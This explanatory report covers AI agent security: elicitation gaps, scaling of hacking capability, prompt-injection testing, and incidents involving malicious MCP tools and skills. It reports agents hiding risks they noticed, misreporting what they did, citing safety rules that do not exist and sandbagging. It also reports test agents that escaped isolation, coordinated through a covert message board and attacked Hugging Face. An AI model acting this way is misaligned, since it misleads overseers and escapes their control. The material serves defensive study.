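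Agents sometimes fail to report a danger they have noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a project file replaces a software module that the agent means to run. The agent triggered the substitute's hidden code in 62 runs. It expressed awareness of a risk during 46 of them (74%) but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports (21%). Independent records of file changes showed that some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run.

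Unlike the omissions an agent inherits from a tool description, these involved relevant information that the agent had but didn't pass on, so a more specific question might have helped. A user could ask which files the agent didn't open, or whether it noticed anything unsafe, but would still need to check the answers against the logs.

Permissions are harder for an agent to report accurately, because the rules may be in the application's settings, where the model can't see them. The agent may discover a limit only when a call fails. More troublingly, *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that agents that exceeded their authorization often asked for permission afterward, as if they hadn't yet acted. When the user refused, they said they couldn't complete the action, although it had already succeeded. The false reports persisted even when the researchers inserted the true activity log into the agent's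 context.

An agent may also cite a restriction that doesn't exist. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, some agents whose tools had silently failed told the user that privacy or safety rules prevented them from answering. This happened in 0.25% of responses under a neutral prompt and 3.95% under a prompt to prioritize privacy and data security. A buyer who believed such an answer would credit the agent with a safeguard it doesn't have.

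## Capabilities that appear only under thorough testing

According to *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a larger computing budget let leading models reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled human about 14 hours, up from about 2. Even a complete and accurate tool list therefore doesn't determine an agent's attack surface. What an attacker could do with a shell, for example, also depends on the model, the software around it, the number of attempts and the effort someone puts in.

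### The elicitation gap

Capability elicitation is deliberate effort to bring out the most a model or agent can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. The elicitation gap is the difference this effort makes:

elicitation gap = score after serious effort − score in an ordinary test

An agent might solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks in a quick test and 55% after a week of work on its prompts and tools.

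Early guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, are meant to help testers measure what people could get from a model with a plausible amount of extra work. They distinguish spurious failures from real ones. If a model declines a task on the false premise that it can't use the internet, the failure is spurious, and the tester should fix the problem and run the task again. Incorrect reasoning about a difficult technical concept may reflect a real limit. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

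Thorough testing has no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible. The gap between ordinary and thorough test results therefore depends on how basic the ordinary test was and how hard the testers then tried.

### Larger computing budgets

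Testers usually limit how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can process during a task. AISI's 2-hour estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and its 14-hour estimate assumed 50 million. Both estimates are for tasks on which a model has an 80% chance of success. The higher estimate is rough because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

Some abilities don't appear when a model is tested on a small token budget. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company-style network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

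Many attackers can afford larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain cost more than the last.

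Outside cybersecurity, the results vary much more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over scores at the top of the usual token range.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
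| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are partly due to their high starting points. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference even though the usual limit was tiny. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

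McFadyen and colleagues also reanalyzed AISI's hacking tests and found that all ten models were still improving on the shorter tasks when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Even these high-budget scores therefore understate what the models could do. Testers often report the score at which a model stops improving, but METR (2026) points out that no such score exists if the model keeps improving.

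Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks in the table by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether they have broken into a system or obtained a password.

Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on hacking challenges rose steadily with spending, while the best models came close to their maximum performance on security investigations within about 20 tool calls.

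These tests measure what a model can do for a user who wants it to succeed. Someone who hijacks another person's agent with an email may get only a short run before the agent reaches the operator's spending limit or the user notices, so the high-budget results are closer to a worst case for that kind of attack.

### The software around the model

A scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and manages its memory. Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the budget. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software problems in a benchmark when run in a simple scaffold, and 62.2% in the best public one. Some of that gap probably arose because the best scaffolds often include prompts written for the benchmark.

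*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five newer models on tasks that require web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. That gap falls to 14 points if attempts affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. Opus did worst with a simple loop that used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the tool may explain part of the difference.

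A reader can't assume that a more elaborate scaffold gets more out of a model than a basic one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

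Attackers can also improve an agent themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-weight model that initially solved 58% of 36 hacking problems from a high-school competition. Less than $36 of computing raised its success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. The most effective method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. The model is now old and the problems were easy, but the improvement required no outside expertise.

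Much of that gain depended on being able to try again. An attacker can make repeated attempts on a copied file, but a website may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations.

### Checking a developer's claim

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI compared that description with the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found strong support for the claim about exploitation but couldn't tell how much the model had improved at finding weaknesses.

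Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Some commentators had seen no lead, partly because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models had nearly reached the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

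Independent testing also supports the claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model later completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

At 21 major organizations, the number of serious software weaknesses reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for organizations to search their software with the new model, Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

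The number of weaknesses found depends on both the model and the effort spent. Measuring the model's contribution requires comparing it with an older model on the same budget.

The choice of model can still make a very large difference to what an agent can do with the same tools. The description of a shell tool, for example, would be the same for each of the models below. On a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

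### How the model affects security

The model also affects how easily an attacker can take control of an agent. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models in the same set of agents and found that some resisted attack much better than others.

The method relies on "threat snapshots", which freeze an agent at the moment an attack reaches the model. Each snapshot records everything the model would read at that point, where the attacker's text goes, and how to score the result. In one example, an attacker has altered a coding assistant's rules file to tell the model to add a malicious software package. The researchers can swap in another model while keeping everything else the same.

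Researchers built snapshots of ten agents, each with three levels of defense. To get realistic attacks, they turned the snapshots into an online game, in which 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks. They kept the 210 strongest and tried each one five times on every model.

- **Reasoning.** Most models were harder to attack when they reasoned before answering. The exceptions were two very small models, which became easier to attack.
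- **Size.** Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in its family, was the most secure model in the test.
- **General ability.** More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th.
- **Access to the weights.** Models that companies keep private generally did better than those anyone can download. The companies may add filters around their private models, however, so this doesn't show that the models themselves are safer.

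On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means a more successful attack, the 210 selected attacks averaged 0.56, while the weaker attacks the researchers released publicly averaged 0.18. Someone who tested an agent with only the public attacks could greatly overestimate its security.

The rankings date from late 2025 and cover only single steps. They don't measure how likely a poisoned document is to reach the agent, or what other software might block the result. Most of the researchers work for Lakera, which sells AI security products. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat security tests whenever a vendor changes an agent's model, even if the tool list stays the same.

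### Ordinary settings that lead to harm

An agent with the same model and skill can behave very differently depending on its settings. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) studied the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. For 75.1% of the skills, they found at least one set of OpenClaw settings that led the agent to take a harmful action its user had not requested.

OpenClaw's settings are text files that cover, for example, the agent's personality, memory, user and scheduled tasks. The researchers used a model to propose 1,590 harmful actions, such as deleting messages in bulk. They then searched for ordinary-looking changes to the settings or the user's request that would lead the agent to take each action. The search tried up to 125 versions and succeeded for 39.2% of the actions.

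With the Slack skill, for example, the search added a principle of "Digital Hygiene" to the agent's personality and scheduled a regular cleanup. The agent then deleted messages in bulk without asking, although no attacker was involved. With a weather skill, also without an attacker, a scheduled check for extreme conditions led the agent to send its user made-up storm warnings.

Scheduled tasks often caused trouble. About 69% of the successful searches had changed the file that controls these tasks, and agents running on a schedule rarely asked the user for confirmation.

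A separate model rated 91.8% of the successful settings as benign, but that standard was generous because the model checked only for manipulative tactics and direct requests for the harmful action. Many people would consider the new Slack principle dangerous because it explicitly discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation.

Among the 100 most downloaded skills, the search found harmful behavior in 80, while OpenClaw's own scan had flagged 38 and the malware scanner VirusTotal had flagged 15. Those scans look for malicious content in the skill files, and many of the skills they passed may contain none. But neither a clean scan nor a single sandbox run with one set of settings shows how an agent will behave once a user has personalized it.

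The main test used one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B. On a smaller set of 25 skills, the search succeeded for 32.5% to 75.3% of the actions, depending on the model. The tools were simulated, so real services might have blocked some actions or returned different results. The study shows that harmful settings exist but doesn't measure how many people have them, so the 75.1% figure is not an estimate of the share of users at risk.

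### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a dangerous action succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Testers are less likely to miss it if they make more attempts, as with repeated questioning of an agent. With ten attempts, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 150, they would have about a 95% chance.

By the same reasoning, if all n attempts fail, a tester can rule out success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3/n for large n.

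| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 2% action at least once | Success rates that a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Above 95% |
| 10 | 18% | Above 26% |
| 50 | 64% | Above 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | Above 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Above 0.3% |

A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. To be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once, a company would need to run about 2,800 attempts in its own tests and see every one fail.

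Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. One likely reason is that nearly every attack failed on some test cases, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. Repeating one attack 150 times may therefore reveal less than trying 150 different attacks.

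A test that finds no successful attacks also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

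Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the result would rule out a success rate above about 2.3%. But attackers look for methods the testers didn't try, so the real rate could be higher. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

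More thorough testing can make a clean result more convincing, but a test score still can't set a firm upper limit on a model's capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that such a limit depends on assumptions about how well the elicitation worked, and calls this "a messy empirical question". A model may also underperform when it recognizes that it is being tested.

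Scores from heavy testing can overstate what an agent will do in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Few users would submit hundreds of answers or use 50 million tokens on one request. A score from ordinary testing is a better guide to routine work, but someone deciding which permissions to grant should also consider what a determined attacker could achieve.

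Technical restrictions can rule out more than tests can. If an agent has no route out of its sandbox, it can't upload a file, no matter how capable its model is or how often an attacker tries. If an agent has a shell and an open internet connection, even thousands of tests without an upload would show only that uploads were rare under the conditions tested.

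## Incidents in which a description left out a danger

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had coordinated through a service whose stated purpose was installing software. This is the most serious of several documented cases from September 2025 to November 2026 in which a description left out a danger. Careful reading of the description alone could seldom have revealed the danger, but checking something outside it, such as who had published a tool, sometimes would have.

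### An email tool that copied every message

Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. In September 2025, an impersonator published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It was an MCP server for sending email through Postmark. The impersonator had copied the code of Postmark's own project, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Lifeboat Foundation's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users' emails* reports that the description was also copied.

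The tool sent email as described, but from version 1.0.16 it also sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark, which had no involvement in the package, confirmed the copying. The model could not detect this, because it wrote an ordinary request to send an email and the server's code added the extra recipient afterward. Even a user who approved each email would have seen only the recipients in the model's request.

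The security company Koi discovered the copying after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behavior. When Koi contacted the developer, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies that were already installed kept sending users' emails to the outside address.

Neither Postmark nor Koi names a victim or reports how many emails the impersonator received. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were exposing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledged that this was guesswork. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and treated each of those as a separate organization.

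Other sources suggest that the package had little time to spread. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the hostile version to September 17. A public advisory, Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), followed on September 26. Paubox, an email company, counts 1,643 downloads, which would include the harmless versions and any repeat downloads by the same user. The dates also make it doubtful that the tool had become part of developers' daily routine, as Koi described, because all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days.

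Even a careful reader could not have detected the copying from the description. Someone who read the code could have found it, although it took up only one line. The easiest check was to look up the publisher. Postmark lists its official tools in its documentation and had not released its MCP server on npm. A user who checked the documentation would have had good reason to avoid the package, even while its code was still harmless.

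### A skill that relied on an outside web page

In June 2026, the security company AIR published the results of a test with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill was advertised as a way to build a web page for a user's brand after a short interview, using Google Stitch, a real design tool. It was competently written and contained no malicious code.

The skill also told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside web page. That page looked like Google's documentation but belonged to AIR, which changed it after the skill had passed review. The skill's own files stayed the same, but agents that used it then received different instructions.

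The Hacker News (2026) reports that every skill scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), these included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The scanners may have been right about the files, which contained nothing harmful, but a user could easily have assumed the result covered everything the agent would later read.

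The public learned about the change because AIR announced it. AIR designed the test to do little harm, and it collected only users' email addresses. AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, but both news reports attribute that number to AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against public records on GitHub and found the skill still available there three months later. This confirms that a public collection had accepted the skill, but not how many agents used it.

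The only specific clue for a careful reader was that the web address wasn't Google's. Hoppe thinks nobody would notice this without knowing the real address by heart. That may be too pessimistic, because a reader could have looked up Google's site and compared the addresses. But the reader would have needed a reason to check, and the setup instructions looked like those an honest developer would write for a new tool.

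The reader could also have inferred, more generally, that the agent would follow text that someone could change after the review. This was true and important, but nearly all the skills with outside dependencies that Pandey and colleagues studied could change in a similar way, so it would not have distinguished brand-landingpage from the others.

### Copied skills that later turned hostile

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a case in which attackers changed the skills themselves. They copied existing skills and published them under similar names on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. Someone comparing a copy with the original would at first have found nothing malicious.

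Once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and access keys and send them out. A skill that a user had installed for a routine task could then expose the user's cloud accounts and databases.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, uncovered the campaign. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it identified, but users had to delete their installed copies themselves.

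Zenity could not say how many people lost credentials, but it reported that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installs rather than people, and an install doesn't prove that the agent ever ran a hostile version. TechRadar repeats Zenity's number without independently confirming it.

Reading the files on the day of installation could not have revealed the theft, because the attackers only added the instructions for it in a later update. The similar name was a warning sign, though, and someone who reread the files after the update might have found the new instructions.

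A user who had kept version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the copying, and a copy of a skill saved before the attackers' update would not have contained their instructions. Keeping old versions would not have helped in AIR's test, because the reviewed files never changed. The user would have needed to stop the agent from following the outside page, or review that page as part of the skill each time it changed.

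Some copied skills are dangerous from the start and still pass review. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that AIR reported in November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills that also installed a program for stealing data. One was still listed on skills.sh and marked as having passed three security audits.

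An audit mark is also a description, written by someone other than the skill's author. Three passes may all come from automated scans that miss similar dangers, though a reader may reasonably think that three experts have vouched for the skill. AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malicious files, but 413 were forks (copies of other repositories). The total therefore measures how far the files had spread, not how many computers they had infected.

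### Text that reviewers can't see

A reviewer and an agent can also receive different text from the same file. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), part of a series on an analysis of 35,878 skills, describes how a malicious skill can look to a reviewer like ordinary instructions for a useful task. The agent receives additional instructions and may follow them with the user's authority.

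Two demonstrations show that a skill file can contain instructions a reviewer may not see. *When Skills Lie* (2026) uses the example of a coding assistant with a skill for formatting code. Some passages in a skill file don't appear on the formatted page that a person would normally read, but the model still receives them. The study found that these passages could influence a model even when the user's request was harmless. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a researcher added instructions to a real OpenAI skill using characters that people can't see but some models can interpret.

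VirusTotal found its cases by examining 35,878 skills in bulk. That figure is not a count of skills with hidden instructions or a measure of harm. The two demonstrations show that models can be influenced in this way, but they didn't involve real victims.

Even a careful reader could not have found the hidden passages by looking only at the formatted page. The raw file would have revealed some of them, but detecting invisible characters requires software that flags them.

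In February, VirusTotal (2026) had already added a tool that largely ignores descriptions. A language model reads the whole skill, including any scripts it refers to, and summarizes "what it actually does from a security perspective". This is a sensible response to false descriptions, and a model that reads the raw file should also receive hidden text that a person would miss. But that text could influence the model too, so its summary is not an independent record of what the skill does.

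### Isolated agents that could leave each other messages

The dangerous capability in the OpenAI case came from the environment where the company tested its own agents, not from a hostile tool or skill.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In its statement of July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that the agents could use the network only to install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI also intended the agents to be isolated from one another.

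The public statement came out after the attack, so no outsider had relied on it beforehand. It is still useful evidence because it describes how OpenAI had meant the environment to work.

The description leaves out that many agents shared the package service, Artifactory, which doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore see traces of what other agents were installing, and they worked out how to leave messages for one another. Wijk and colleagues understand that this required only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI likewise states in its technical report that agents had built an earlier message board in May without exploiting a vulnerability.

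OpenAI's technical report names a shell, Python, a browser and package installation among the tools an agent could have. That list omits sending messages, so a reader could have found it accurate and still not known that the agents could communicate.

The description also left out that agents could reach the internet through the package service. The service was supposed to go online only to fetch packages, but agents exploited a flaw to use its connection freely. OpenAI could have learned from the product's design that it didn't separate users, but even the company that made the product didn't know about the flaw.

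OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times before it understood what was happening:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorized internet access.
- **June 27.** An alert led responders to agents that were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5.** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. OpenAI shut it down and later rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.
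- **July 8.** Agents created a new message board.
- **July 19 and 20.** Another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then connected to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the messages. The company had the information but had not revised its understanding of what the agents could do.

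The first public account was incomplete too. The July 21 statement explains how the agents reached the internet but doesn't mention the messages between them. It also doesn't name the package service, and neither did Hugging Face's initial post (Fortune, 2026). Until OpenAI named it a week later, an outsider could not have looked up whether the product isolated its users from one another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that, of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined. The agents' ability to communicate, which the description did not list, therefore contributed directly to the scale of the attack.

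The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models. Their evidence is limited because they worked on site for six days and concentrated on activity between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data, but the totals are good approximations. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

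A careful reader of the July 21 statement could have inferred part of the danger. OpenAI described the service as a proxy and cache for public package registries. Such a service normally needs its own internet connection, so it was an obvious place to look for a route to the internet. In no-box analysis, a flaw that let agents use this connection was a plausible weakness, though not a necessary one.

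The reader could not have inferred the message board with the same confidence. The statement doesn't specify whether the agents shared one copy of the service or whether the service kept them apart. A security expert might have asked both questions, but the answers were in the system's configuration. The relevant words are also much easier to pick out once you know how the incident ended. A reader who flagged every shared service would raise many false alarms.

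Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One incident can't establish that for every company. The main model involved was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full hacking ability. But the incident does make the advantage of technical restrictions over tests less certain, because the claim that a sandbox has "no route out" usually rests on someone's description of it, which can be incomplete.

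### Where the largest numbers come from

Most of the widely quoted figures in these cases come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. The figures may still be accurate, but news coverage often adds no independent evidence.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 downloads a week of postmark-mcp | Koi, a security vendor | Downloads, including repeats | Paubox, also a vendor, gives 1,643 in total |
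| 26,000 agents reached by the test skill | AIR, a security vendor | Agents, by AIR's own count | News reports that cite AIR |
| 1.7 million installs of one skill family | Zenity Labs, part of a security vendor | Installs, not people | TechRadar, which cites Zenity |
| 487 repositories with malicious files | AIR | Repositories, mostly forks | ThreatRoundup, which cites AIR |
| 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Agents, from data that OpenAI supplied | Cybersecurity Dive, which cites the same investigation |

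The evidence that these omissions occurred is fairly strong, but the number of people they affected is uncertain. Postmark confirmed the fake package's behavior, Hoppe found the test skill's files, Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' actions.

### Why incidents can't show how common omissions are

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of omission can happen. It can also show how the omission led to harm, which a code audit usually can't. AIR's test, for example, showed that a clean scan doesn't necessarily cover every instruction an agent might later get from a skill.

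Cases are much less useful for estimating how often omissions occur. Let N be the number of components in use, p the share with a dangerous omission, and d the share of those omissions that someone discovers and reports. The expected number of reported cases is then:

reported cases = N × p × d

Suppose that a marketplace has 50,000 skills and researchers report five dangerous omissions. If they found every omission, 0.01% of the skills have one. If they found only one in 100, about 500 skills have one, or 1%. We can therefore infer little from the number of incidents about how common dangerous omissions are, unless we can also estimate what fraction of them researchers find.

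Omissions can go unnoticed for months even on a marketplace that screens its skills. ClawHub began screening what people published after the first malicious skills appeared there. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. ClawHub removed them only after Unit 42 reported them, and without that report they would not appear in any list of incidents.

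Which incidents people discover also depends on what they monitor. Koi's product watches for changes in published packages, so it was well placed to catch the email tool. A security vendor might never learn of an omission in a company's private agent. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but the earlier message boards at OpenAI had no outside victim to notice them. Reported cases therefore overrepresent public marketplaces and omissions that cause visible harm.

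Accurate descriptions are missing from the record because nobody writes an incident report when a tool does what its description promised. Someone who read only about incidents might therefore conclude that descriptions nearly always mislead. Audits of registries are a better guide because they include components with no problem. Even the audits leave a wide range, since nobody has validated the hostile-intent labels on mismatches in skills, and sandbox tests confirm only the malicious skills that act maliciously during a run.

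More systematic records would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. To estimate how often agents misbehave, the companies would also have to record how many runs they monitored without finding a problem.
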